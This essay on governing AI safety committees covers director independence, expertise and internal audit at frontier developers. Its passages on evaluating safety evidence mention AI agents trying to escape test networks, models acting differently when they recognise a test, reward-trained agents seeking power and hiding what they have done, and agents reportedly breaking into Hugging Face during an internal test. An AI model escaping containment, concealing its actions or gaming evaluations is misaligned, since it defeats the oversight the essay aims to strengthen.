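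NYSE rules also leave out some large financial ties. If a director is an executive of a university or charity, the company's gifts to it do not count as payments, though the company must disclose very large ones. Owning a lot of shares does not disqualify a director either, because "the concern is independence from management". That makes sense for an audit committee protecting shareholders, but a large shareholder on a safety committee may be independent of the chief executive and just as keen to release the model.

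### The Oracle case

Delaware, where OpenAI and many other large American companies are incorporated, has a broader test. When shareholders sue, its courts have to decide whether directors were independent, and they can consider ties that the stock exchanges' rules don't list. The best-known example is *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (Strine, 2003), a decision about the software company Oracle.

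Shareholders had accused four Oracle directors of selling shares in January 2001 while knowing the company would miss its forecasts. Larry Ellison, the founder and chief executive, had sold about $894 million worth. Oracle gave two directors full authority to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. Both were Stanford University professors who had joined the board after the sales, and neither had any income from Oracle beyond directors' pay. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and their 1,110-page report concluded that Oracle should drop the case.

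The accused directors then turned out to have close ties to Stanford, most of which the report had not mentioned. One was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the investigators. Another, Donald Lucas, had given the university $4.1 million of his own money and chaired a family foundation that had given $11.7 million more. The institute where one investigator was a senior fellow had a conference centre named after Lucas. Ellison's medical foundation had paid or pledged nearly $10 million, and he had discussed funding a $170 million scholarship programme around the time the two investigators joined the board.

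Both investigators had tenure and neither raised money for Stanford, so nobody could have punished them for recommending a lawsuit. They argued that they were independent because none of the accused could dominate or control them. Strine rejected this test because two rich brothers on the same board would pass it, though nobody sensible would let one investigate the other. He considered whether a director was "for any substantial reason" unable to decide purely on the company's interests, and said those reasons could include friendship, collegiality and standing in an institution. He wrote that courts could not assume directors are "persons of unusual social bravery", and he refused to end the case.

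The court later ruled for the defendants on the trading claims, so the professors may well have been right. But the judge could not rely on their conclusion because of their ties, and the parties had to argue the case anyway. An AI company would have the same difficulty getting the public to trust a safety committee's favourable findings if the committee's members had ties to management.

The case was unusual because the investigators had to prove their own independence, whereas in most disputes the shareholders have to give reasons for doubting it. Dallum (2009) notes that courts rarely refuse such a committee's request to end a case. Delaware has since moved closer to the exchanges' approach. A 2025 law on deals with insiders and controlling shareholders added presumptions "aligned with exchange-based independence standards", according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware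 General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*. In disputes over such deals, a director who has passed the exchange's test now starts with an advantage. The state's Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the law in February 2026 (Sidley, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments*).

### Five candidates

Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion voluntarily applies the audit committee rules to the five candidates below for its safety committee. Assume that the board considers each candidate's ties to the company immaterial.

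A biology professor might study whether AI models could help someone make a pathogen, with the company giving her university $3 million a year for her laboratory. She would pass the independence tests because gifts to a university don't count. Even if the money were payment for research, it would be far below 2% of a large university's revenue. If the company also paid her $20,000 a year for advice, she would be under NYSE's $120,000 limit but would fail Rule 10A-3. The rules would therefore exclude her for the $20,000 but not for the $3 million, which pays her researchers' salaries. Her tie to the company is closer than those in the Oracle case, where most of the money went to other parts of the university.

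A partner in a venture capital firm represents the firm's fund, which holds 8% of the voting shares. He also passes the independence test, because the firm is below the 10% limit and sells no services to the company. The fund's stake is worth $40 billion, so it would lose $2 billion if delaying a model cut the share price by 5%. If the firm keeps a fifth of the fund's gains and he receives a tenth of that, the delay would cost him $40 million. He might gladly vote to dismiss a bad chief executive, but he has a large financial interest in every launch.

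A software business with revenue of $10 billion buys $150 million of services a year from an AI company. Its chief executive passes the independence test because the limit for her business is 2% of its revenue, or $200 million. But her business's products run on the AI company's models. Withdrawing a dangerous model could break those products, and she would also like early access to the next model.

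A former head of the company's testing team who left 37 months ago and still holds $30 million of its shares would pass both of these independence rules. The three-year bar on former employees would have expired, and shares do not count as a fee. She would have failed the five-year rule that NYSE first proposed. She would know which questions to ask, but she would be judging tests she designed and people she hired, and most of her wealth would depend on the result.

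Finally, a retired Treasury official has never worked for the company, owns none of its shares and knows nobody there except the chief executive, who met him at a conference and suggested him for the board. He is the most independent of the five on paper, but his pension is $120,000 a year and the board seat pays $400,000. Both tests exclude board fees, however large. If the chief executive persuades the board not to renominate him, the official loses more than three-quarters of his income.

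All five pass, but their conflicts differ in how easily the company can deal with them. The official's conflict depends on the terms of the job, which the company can change. The company could also stop funding the professor's laboratory, or pay through a body it does not control, although she might still hope for money later. The customer's chief executive could withdraw from decisions that affect her products, but those would probably include many of the important ones. The former employee could sell her shares and stay out of reviews of her old work. The investor is the hardest to accept, because he would have to sit out almost every decision about a release. Since most experts in the field have ties to the developers, a company may reasonably prefer the professor to someone who has no conflict but doesn't know the subject.

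### Paying directors in shares

Companies often pay directors partly in shares, so that they gain when shareholders do. Shareholders collect the profits if a risky release goes well, and they can lose only the value of their shares if it goes badly. Supporters could argue that paying directors in shares still helps safety, since a serious accident would hurt the share price, but the damage to the public could be far greater than the value of the company.

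A delay can lower the share price immediately, whereas the accident it prevents might have happened years later or not at all. A director with $3 million in shares loses $300,000 if the price falls 10%, perhaps as much as a year's board fees. If some of those shares are unvested, meaning the director forfeits them by leaving early, management also has leverage over any director it can push off the board.

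Paying directors in cash avoids both effects. A high fee can still make a director anxious to keep the seat, as with the retired official, so the length of the appointment also matters.

### Founders who control the votes

A founder with most of the votes, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, can replace any director. Under the formal tests, a director with no other tie to the founder or the company still counts as independent.

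The exchanges relax their rules for companies controlled by a founder. Under NYSE rules, if one person or group holds more than 50% of the votes for directors, the company does not need a majority of independent directors. It also doesn't need independent committees for nominations and executive pay. It must still have an independent audit committee, but the founder can vote its members out.

A founder may have great influence with far fewer votes. In 2018 a Delaware court let shareholders sue over another Oracle deal involving Ellison without first asking the board to act. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Chancery Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Oracle Shareholder Derivative Action* (2018) reports that the court found the board insufficiently independent of him. After a trial, the same judge ruled in 2023 that Ellison had not controlled the deal. According to the Harvard Law School Forum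 on Corporate Governance (2023), the judge held that a respected founder's potential to influence the board was not enough to establish control, and praised the independent committee that had negotiated the purchase with its own advisers. The outcome suggests that directors can act independently of a powerful founder if they have a clear task and outside help. Fox Rothschild's *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court* explains that Delaware's 2025 law replaced the courts' open-ended inquiry with a definition of a controlling shareholder based on votes and rights to appoint directors.

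A chief executive can prevail over a board without any votes, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. The directors had full legal power over him, but they could not run the company without its staff and investors.

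A listed company must announce a director's departure within days, and removing a safety director in the middle of a safety dispute would attract attention from journalists and regulators. A founder who wants to avoid this attention can wait for the next annual election and nominate someone else.

*Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2017) proposes giving public investors a say in electing or keeping some independent directors at controlled companies. This would help if the founder were enriching himself at other shareholders' expense, but it would do less for safety because those shareholders also profit from a fast release. A safety director needs to be protected by someone without a financial stake, such as the trust that appoints most of Anthropic's board. OpenAI must give California advance notice of changes to its committee's authority, but this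 offers weaker protection because the foundation's board could still replace the members.

### What independence has achieved on audit committees

Researchers have studied audit committees far more than safety committees, because accounting failures leave public records they can count. In *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (2002), April Klein used 692 yearly observations of large American companies from the early 1990s. Companies whose audit committees were more independent had smaller abnormal accruals. These are accounting entries for money not yet received or paid that are larger than the company's business would predict, and they can be a sign that managers are manipulating profits. The difference was clearest between committees with a minority of independent directors and those with a majority, and she found no significant further benefit from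 making every member independent.

In *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (2004), Lawrence Abbott, Susan Parker and Gary Peters matched 88 companies that had to correct their published accounts in the 1990s with 88 similar companies that did not. Companies with fully independent audit committees were significantly less likely to have had to correct their accounts, as were companies whose committees met at least four times a year. A comparison of 44 companies that had committed fraud with 44 that had not gave similar results. The study links independence to fewer corrections, but because the researchers chose equal numbers of companies with and without corrections, it doesn't directly show how many corrections an independent committee would prevent.

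Roberta Romano was more sceptical in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She reviewed sixteen studies and found that most showed no benefit from full independence. She thought Congress had imposed the requirement without good evidence. Klein's results partly support her, since a majority of independent members seemed to be enough in that sample.

The findings may differ because companies chose their own committees. A careful, honest company may both appoint independent directors and keep accurate accounts, so the two would be correlated even if the directors had no effect on the accounts. The studies also measured formal independence. If some of the directors classed as independent were the chief executive's friends, the studies would understate the benefit of real independence.

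Later work has dealt with both problems. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, 2010) studied companies that had to add independent directors because of the new rules, so its results are less likely to reflect well-run companies choosing more independence. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and got worse where they couldn't. Frontier AI developers seem extremely hard for outsiders to learn about, because the evidence is technical, secret and quickly out of date. Appointing independent directors there without giving them staff and access to records might achieve very little.

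Formal tests also miss many personal ties. In *It Pays to Have Friends*, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim (2009) examined America's 100 largest companies between 1996 and 2005. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent. The figure fell to 62% when they also considered directors' social ties to the chief executive, such as a shared university or military background. Boards that passed both tests paid chief executives less and were more likely to replace them after poor results.

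*The Audit Committee: Management Watchdog or Personal Friend of the CEO?* (Bruynseels and Cardinaels, 2014) found that companies bought less auditing and showed more signs of manipulating profits when audit committee members knew the chief executive through clubs or charities. Professional ties did not have this effect. This is encouraging for AI companies, whose directors may have worked with the executives before, although friendship and professional contact can be hard to separate in such a small field.

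Who appoints the directors also seems to matter. *Co-opted Boards* (2014), by Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, found that boards were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance when a larger share of their directors had joined after the chief executive took office. This was true even when those directors were formally independent.

All this evidence concerns accounts, pay and dismissals, and it may not apply to safety committees. Still, it gives a company good reason to look beyond the exchange's checklist and to protect directors after appointing them.

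### Terms that protect independence

A company can write the most useful protections into the committee's charter and the directors' letters of appointment:

- Each member serves a single fixed term of, say, six years, so that nobody has to please management to be nominated again. The terms end in different years, which keeps experience on the committee and stops a new chief executive from replacing everyone at once.
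- Only serious misconduct or incapacity justifies early removal. The board gives its reasons in writing to the member and to an outside body, such as a trust or a state attorney general. A founder with a majority of the votes signs a contract to respect this, and the company fills any vacancy within 60 days.
- Members receive a fixed cash fee and no shares or bonuses. They sell any shares they already own before joining, and accept no other money from the company while they serve or for three years afterwards.
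- Every year, members disclose gifts to their employers, research funding, investments and friendships with executives. A member with a conflict leaves the room for the discussion as well as the vote, and the minutes record it. Anyone who has to do this often gives up the seat.
- Part of every meeting takes place without executives. The committee also meets the chief audit executive and the external auditor alone, on fixed dates, so that nobody has to request a private conversation and explain why.

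## Choosing members who can judge the evidence

The retired Treasury official could accept all of these terms and still be a poor member of a safety committee. He would be free to object to a dangerous release, but he might not recognize that it was dangerous.

Suppose management reports to the committee that, in 100 trials, an AI agent never tried to leave its sealed test network. Before relying on that result, a member has to find out whether the test could have detected the danger, whether a capable attacker tried to defeat the safeguards, and what the result does not cover.

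Members need some arithmetic to judge a test result. If an AI agent tries to escape in one run out of every 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 trials will show no attempts, yet a company that starts 10,000 similar runs a day should expect about ten attempts a day. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, so a member should ask how the testers looked for signs of that. If the test measured a dangerous skill, such as hacking, the member should ask how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, because a half-hearted attempt can make a capable model look harmless.

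Testing safeguards requires someone to try to defeat them. If two contractors with ordinary customer accounts tried for three days and failed, the committee has learned little about what a criminal group could do in six months. It has learned even less about what a foreign government could do if it stole the model and ran it without the company's filters. A member should ask who attacked the safeguards, for how long and with what access, and whether anyone attacked again after the engineers fixed the weaknesses.

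Finally, the testers may have used an early version of the model, or tested it without the web access customers will get. They may also have considered only customers' use of the model and not the company's internal use, although OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

Any director could ask these questions, and management will have answers ready, so a member's expertise matters most in the follow-up. If an executive says the testers found no sign that the model recognised the test, a specialist will ask what signs they could have detected, while a director without that background will probably accept the answer.

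### Five kinds of expertise

Very few people could ask good follow-up questions on all these subjects. A committee of five could divide them as follows:

| Member's background | A question this member can pursue | What the committee loses without this member |
|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation and alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) | Could this test have caught the behaviour, and might the model have recognised it as a test? | It accepts a pass from a weak test |
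| Information security | Who attacked the safeguards, and what access did they have? | It assumes that safeguards that stop ordinary users will also stop skilled attackers |
| Safety engineering in an industry such as aviation or nuclear power | Could one fault defeat several safeguards at once? | It checks safeguards one at a time and treats near misses as good news |
| Audit | Who chose the sample, and who supplied the evidence? | It can't tell a claim that someone checked from one that someone repeated |
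| Law | What must the company report, and what can the committee order? | It relies on management's lawyers to explain its own duties and powers |

A safety engineer can help the committee judge whether safeguards are likely to fail together, a contribution that is easy to underrate. Suppose a model has two filters to block requests for help with weapons, and each misses one attack in 100. If they fail independently, an attack gets past both about once in 10,000 attempts. If both filters were built from the same underlying model, they may share the same blind spots, and attacks could get past both close to once in 100 attempts. An AI specialist might notice this too, but engineers in older industries routinely look for shared causes of failure.

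If internal audit sampled twenty tests from a list that management supplied, an auditor would notice that the sample could not include any test that management had left off. The auditor would ask for the computer logs and compare them with the list.

An outside adviser may not be a good substitute for a lawyer on the committee. *Banking on the Lawyers* (Guernsey, Masconale and colleagues, 2023), a study of American financial companies between 1999 and 2017, found that the share with a lawyer on the board rose from about 40% to more than 70%. Companies with lawyer-directors took more risk in ordinary times and less in a crisis, and they were worth more. The benefit was greater on boards whose other directors had specialised skills, which the researchers attribute to lawyers' experience in questioning experts and explaining their answers to everyone else. They also argue that a director hears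 of problems earlier than an outside lawyer does, and that colleagues are more willing to follow advice from someone who shares responsibility for the outcome.

Banks were more likely to elect a lawyer when they faced lawsuits or performed badly, so the lawyers may not have caused all of these differences. The study also measures value to investors, which is not a safety committee's purpose. But specialists on a safety committee would have the same difficulty understanding one another.

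The announced members of OpenAI's committee cover three of the five backgrounds. Kolter and Christiano know AI evaluation and alignment, Nakasone once ran the National Security Agency, and Seligman is a lawyer. D'Angelo has run technology companies. None of these members is known mainly for audit or for safety engineering in another industry. On Anthropic's committee, Narasimhan is a doctor whose company must prove to regulators that its drugs are safe, and Liddell is a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. They may be good at questioning evidence in general, but neither has made a career in AI evaluation or information security, so they will depend heavily on others for both.

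### The financial expert rule

Section 407 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act already requires a listed company to disclose whether its audit committee has at least one "financial expert" and, if it has none, to explain why, but it doesn't require the company to appoint one.

The SEC's definition of an audit committee financial expert, adopted in 2003, has five parts. The expert must understand accounting principles and financial statements, and be able to judge how those principles apply to estimates and reserves. The expert must also have prepared, audited or analysed accounts about as complex as the company's own, or actively supervised people who did. Finally, the expert must understand the controls over financial reporting and what an audit committee does. Under the same rule, being the named expert doesn't increase a director's legal liability, because otherwise few people would agree to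 it.

Companies responded quickly. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart counted 146 financial experts on the boards of America's 500 largest listed companies in 2003 and 832 a year later, according to Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005). The share of boards that named at least one expert rose from 21% to 91%. Just over half of the experts new to audit committees in 2004 were already on the board, so some of the increase came from moving or relabelling existing directors.

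The SEC first proposed a narrow definition of a financial expert that covered mainly accountants, then widened it to include people such as chief executives who had supervised finance staff. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards* (Defond, Hann and Hu, 2005) tested whether the difference mattered to investors. It examined 702 outside directors appointed to audit committees before the Act came into force, and measured how far each company's share price moved over the three days around the announcement, beyond what the overall market would predict. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert and did not react to other financial experts. Most of the rise was at companies that were relatively well governed.

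A share price reflects what investors expect from a director, and investors can be wrong. *Audit committee accounting expertise and changes in financial reporting quality* examined 1,590 appointments between 2003 and 2005 and found no overall change in the quality of companies' accounts after an accounting expert joined.

One reason may be that management influences which expert the company picks. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (2023) reports that more effective experts were less likely to chair the audit committee at companies with powerful chief executives. Companies without effective experts were also more likely to use their accounting discretion to just meet analysts' forecasts. The researchers found no evidence that good experts avoided powerful chief executives. They suspect that chief executives used social ties with the directors who choose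 board candidates to influence the choice, even though the rules exclude chief executives from that decision.

### A definition for AI safety

An AI company could copy the structure of the SEC's rule but would need to define the expert more narrowly. Its charter might define a safety expert as a director who has:

- an understanding of how developers train frontier models, and of how tests of a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards can give false results;
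- the ability to judge whether a test supports the conclusion management draws from it;
- at least three years' experience of designing, running or auditing such tests on systems about as complex as the company's own, including some in the last three years;
- an understanding of the controls that contain a model and protect it from theft;
- an understanding of what the committee can demand and decide.

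The third requirement is the most important because, without it, a company could name an executive who has sold AI products for ten years or an investor who has backed several AI firms. The definition should therefore state that managing, funding or buying AI systems does not count as experience of testing them. Supervising testers should count only if the director reviewed their methods and results.

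The company should publish each expert's name, relevant experience and ties to any AI developer, so that outsiders can judge the choice. The committee should have at least two experts. If only one member understands the evidence, the others can do little except trust that person, and management has to persuade only one director.

Requiring recent experience makes the search harder, because people who have recently tested frontier models often did so at a developer or at an organisation that relies on developers for money or access. A company could widen the search by counting work at universities and government testing institutes, but it would still have few candidates.

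### When experts favour more risk

Evidence from banks suggests that directors who understand a risk may be more willing to take it. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and performed worse during it.

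*Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), an earlier draft of the study, covered between 193 and 322 banks and similar firms a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. The researchers counted directors as experts if they had worked at a financial institution, held a finance job elsewhere, taught a subject such as finance or accounting, or invested professionally. Only 22% of independent directors met this test in 2003 and 27% in 2008. JPMorgan Chase had two experts among twelve at the start of the crisis.

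Banks lost an average of 40% of their share value in 2007 and 2008, and a bank whose proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between banks) lost a further 5%. This link disappeared in the full sample once the researchers allowed for differences in property lending and funding, but it remained among the larger banks. Large banks with more experts had also entered the crisis with less capital to absorb losses. Banks with more experts had done better in 2006, so investors were at first rewarded for the extra risk. Banks with more independent directors tended to have lower risk, measured by how much their share price moved from day to day.

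The experts may not have caused the risk-taking, since banks that already wanted to take risks may have recruited them. The researchers did check whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve anything, and found no evidence that they had. In a smaller study, *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) also found that 200 German cooperative banks took more risk, without performing better, when their supervisory boards had more financial expertise.

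Minton and colleagues (2011) offered two explanations in a summary of their draft and left both for later research to test. The experts may have favoured risk on shareholders' behalf because they understood that shareholders gain more from a successful gamble than they lose from a failed one. Or they may have been comfortable with complicated financial products because they knew them well.

Either could happen at an AI developer. Cash pay and a duty to ignore shareholders' interests, like the one in OpenAI's agreement with California, can reduce the first problem. Familiarity is harder to deal with, because rules about duties won't change it. A researcher who has watched models misbehave harmlessly for ten years may be too relaxed about the next case.

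The findings on audit committees and banks conflict less than they seem to. An audit committee checks whether the accounts are right, and accounting knowledge helps with that. The bank directors also had to decide how much risk to take, and their knowledge gave them no special claim to speak for depositors or taxpayers. A safety committee does both jobs, so it should rely heavily on AI specialists to judge whether a test was sound, but much less to decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

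Experts may also have conflicts of interest. In *Financial Expertise of Directors*, Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2006) found that companies borrowed more after commercial bankers joined their boards, but the extra money went mostly to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities. Companies with investment bankers on their boards had larger bond issues and made worse acquisitions. These results are consistent with directors partly serving their own banks. The researchers concluded that requiring financial expertise might not help shareholders if regulators ignored such conflicts.

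### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano, OpenAI's newest committee member, shows how hard it can be to find an expert without ties. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then evaluated frontier models for the US government. He is still a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

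Few people are better qualified to question a safety report, and he would easily meet the definition above. He left OpenAI about five years before his appointment, so he would also pass the stock exchanges' three-year test for former employees. But he will judge a company he helped build, including its use of a method he helped develop. The announcement doesn't mention whether he owns OpenAI shares, which the public would need to know to judge his independence.

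In his government job, Christiano will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. Otherwise, he could see confidential tests of rivals' models while sitting on the board of OpenAI's parent. The recusal protects the government's work and OpenAI's competitors, but it also prevents one of the government's best evaluators from evaluating models.

The foundation announced no matching recusal on the committee. If the government's center tested an OpenAI model and the committee had to decide how much weight to give the results, Christiano would be assessing his colleagues' work. Disclosing this could be enough, since he would be well placed to explain what the test covered. If the center and OpenAI disagreed about the results, he would do better to leave the decision to the other members.

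In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, figures he described as subjective beliefs. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining the board because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. One of his worries is that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done.

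Someone who has published such views would find it awkward to approve a release casually, which gives outsiders some protection. But a member who joined to improve a company from the inside may accept one compromise after another to keep his influence. Christiano wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment is a good reason to expect the committee to ask better questions, but it is not evidence that OpenAI's models are safe.

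### Getting expertise without depending on insiders

A company can bring in outside advisers, give the committee technical staff, train its members or mix experts with people who have no ties to the industry.

Outside advisers suit narrow questions, such as whether a test of a model's knowledge of viruses was realistic. A committee can hire a different specialist for each question and drop anyone who has a conflict of interest. But the members have to recognise that they need an adviser, and the adviser sees only what the committee sends. Guernsey and colleagues' arguments for having lawyers on boards apply here too, since an adviser who isn't in the room can't interrupt a misleading presentation.

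Technical staff would help more. Three full-time evaluators could read the logs behind a report, repeat a few tests and tell the members before each meeting which claims looked weak. The cost would be trivial for a frontier developer. The staff should answer only to the committee, which should set their pay and should not borrow them from management.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar protections for outside auditors, who come from the same small group of specialists. It calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. It also suggests that several organisations work together where one lacks the necessary expertise. A company could apply the disclosure and cooling-off rules to its committee's staff, although a long cooling-off period would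 exclude many of the people with the most recent experience.

Training costs little and every member should have it, but a few days of teaching won't make someone an evaluator. A lawyer can learn what a sample of 100 trials can miss, but not how to judge whether a particular test of deception is any good. Someone outside management should do the training, since managers might teach members to admire the company's methods. A useful exercise would be to give members an old safety report containing a known mistake and see whether they find it.

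These measures work best with mixed membership. On a committee of five, two members might meet the definition of a safety expert. The company could accept past work for a developer if they have sold their shares. The other three would have no past or present ties to any developer and would bring the remaining skills in the table. The experts could explain the evidence to the others but could not outvote them on whether the risk was acceptable. Neither expert should lead the review of a method or test they helped create.

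The three outsiders could still defer to the experts on everything. If they did, the committee's minutes would show one member asking nearly all the technical questions, the others asking about launch dates and publicity, and the committee never sending a report back for more testing.

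## Setting up the internal audit and testing a safety commitment

Independent, expert directors still need someone to collect evidence for them. At an AI developer, this is mainly internal audit's job. How much the directors learn depends on whom the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, reports to and what the audit staff may examine.

### The reporting line

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) set the profession's rules for internal audit teams. They took effect in January 2025, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton's *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). The Accord does not require companies to follow them, but a committee can require it.

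Under the Standards, the chief audit executive reports to the board on audit work and usually to a senior executive on administrative matters, such as expenses and staffing. The Institute prefers the senior executive to be the CEO, so that the chief audit executive has enough status to challenge other managers. If it is someone else, the Institute considers independence at risk when auditors examine the area that person runs. At an AI developer, the chief audit executive should therefore not report to the head of research or the head of safety.

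The board authorises the auditor's hiring and dismissal with advice from management, while management decides the auditor's pay with input from the board. An executive who disliked the auditor's findings couldn't dismiss the auditor without the board's approval, but could reduce the auditor's bonus. A charter that lets the committee set the auditor's pay would prevent this.

The chief audit executive writes the audit plan, based on a risk assessment that the team must repeat at least once a year. The board approves the plan, the budget and any significant changes. The chief audit executive must explain why the plan leaves out any high-risk area and report any limits on access to information. The Institute also suggests listing the audits the team would do next if it had more money. A safety committee should read that list closely, because it shows what the team does not plan to check this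 year.

The managers under audit usually see the findings first. Auditors must work with them to find the cause of each problem and discuss recommendations with them before finishing the report. The chief audit executive then approves the report and decides who receives it. This order gives engineers a chance to correct mistakes, such as a misread log, but managers can also persuade auditors to weaken a finding before any director knows about it.

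The Standards treat pressure to suppress or change findings as a threat to independence, and they require the chief audit executive to tell the board about disagreements that could stop the team from doing its job. But if an auditor gives in, there is no longer a disagreement to report. The committee's chair could therefore ask to receive each draft on the same day as management, and later a list of every change to a finding or its rating, with the reason.

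The Standards also require the chief audit executive to meet privately with the board. The Institute expects at least one such meeting a year and considers quarterly meetings better. It advises the chief audit executive to tell management about these conversations unless that would be inappropriate, for example because they concern an executive's misconduct. A safety committee could leave this courtesy to management out of its own rules.

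The Accord gives the internal team the job of getting problems fixed, so one rule is directly relevant. If the chief audit executive also runs something that needs auditing, the company must get assurance about it from another source, such as an outside firm that reports independently to the board. If the extra role is temporary, the outside checks must continue for 12 months after it ends. A company that renamed its safety team "internal audit" would need outsiders to audit everything the team still ran.

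The audit team also needs to be assessed. The Standards require an outside assessment at least every five years, so a team formed in December 2026 might not have its first until late 2031. That is far too long for a new team in a new field, and a committee could reasonably ask for an assessment after the first year.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett (2024) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that developers should copy internal audit from other industries before inventing anything new. He started from the fact that directors depend on management for information. A company's head of risk reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells the board how reliable that report is.

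He gives four reasons why a developer's tests of its own models might mislead. Staff may never test for some dangerous ability. Laboratory results may not predict how the model behaves in the real world. The people who build a model often test it too, and they want to release it. Most tests record what a model does without revealing why, so a model that only pretended to be harmless could pass.

Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and try to predict later results from earlier ones, to see how well the results generalise. They could challenge biased interpretations and, if they had the technical skill, test whether the model deceives people. They could also hire hackers to attack the company's defences. Interviewing staff, reading documents and attending meetings could show them whether the company follows its safety framework in practice or only meets its formal requirements.

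Schuett also suggests that internal audit could receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer might trust auditors because they don't work for the manager being reported. The company might accept this because its secrets would stay inside. Schuett acknowledges that receiving such reports is not a typical job for internal auditors.

Auditors who helped decide what a worrying test result means would be doing second-line work. They would do better to observe the discussion silently or review the record afterwards.

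Internal audit would also slow a developer down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods. Correcting them could have added weeks or months, a delay he believes would have been in society's interest and perhaps the company's. He also warns that executives can find informal ways to influence their auditors. He says few people know both auditing and AI, and recommends hiring some auditors to train in AI and some AI specialists to train in auditing.

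Studies in other industries have linked internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to invest in it. Schuett found no research on its benefits at frontier developers, so his case depends on an analogy with other industries. The analogy is fairly strong because directors of AI companies, like directors of banks, rely on information from the people they oversee.

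### Which developers have one

Judging by public information, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function when Schuett wrote. He mentioned a team at Anthropic that tries to show how the company's alignment methods could fail, but that team is closer to a red team than to an internal audit function.

Little had changed by December 2025. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) reported in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that developers hired outsiders to test particular models and obtained security certificates. They saw little evidence that anyone was checking governance across a whole company or compliance with its safety framework, and did not name a developer with an internal audit function. Some safety frameworks mention internal auditors, but that does not establish that an audit team exists.

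Most large listed companies have internal auditors, so Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia may be able to expand teams that already check their financial controls. Once the Accord's signatories have formed their internal teams, outsiders could check whether they meet the strict definition of internal audit by asking each company for the team's charter, the name of its head and the committee that can dismiss that person.

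### Commitment 8 of the European code

Some developers have already promised European regulators something similar. Many frontier developers have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes commitments on systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause.

Under Commitment 8, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, a company must decide and document who assesses how it identifies, ranks, reduces and monitors these risks. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body, which is responsible for oversight. The company can assign this assessment to its own auditors, an outside firm or both.

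Commitment 8 is broader than the Accord in one important way. Under the Accord, auditors check whether controls work as intended, while Commitment 8 concerns whether the company manages systemic risk adequately. A company that has signed both could use one internal audit team for both, provided the team's plan includes adequacy reviews. But because Commitment 8 does not specify a structure, a company might also satisfy it with a weak team.

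Gomez and colleagues wrote partly to help companies carry out this commitment. They compare options for what to audit, who should do it, how often, and which secrets the auditors may see. Their comparisons draw on audit standards and examples from other industries rather than measured results at AI developers.

### What to audit

Auditors should start with the company's most serious risks and trace how each could lead to harm. Suppose the risk is that a customer uses a model for a major cyberattack. Testers have to notice that the model is good at hacking, and executives have to decide whether to release it. Filters must then block dangerous requests, monitoring must catch what the filters miss, and an incident team must respond. Auditors can examine each step.

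Model-level audits examine the model itself, the tests of its abilities and the safeguards trained into it. They provide the most direct evidence of danger, but they require scarce specialists and can delay a release. Their results also go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditors can usefully compare the digital fingerprints of the model the safety team tested and the model customers received, because test results for one version may not apply to another.

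System-level audits cover the controls around the model, such as access, monitoring and protection against theft. Ordinary IT auditors already know how to do much of this work, and the results stay valid for longer. These audits can show whether the company would notice an attack, but not how dangerous the model is.

Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions and what information they have. Auditors might look for a launch that the safety framework stopped or changed, and for any launch that went ahead despite an unresolved objection. These audits are the cheapest and least disruptive kind, but a company's controls can fail even when its documents look sound. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written incident policies in 2017, yet attackers exploited known weaknesses it had not fixed.

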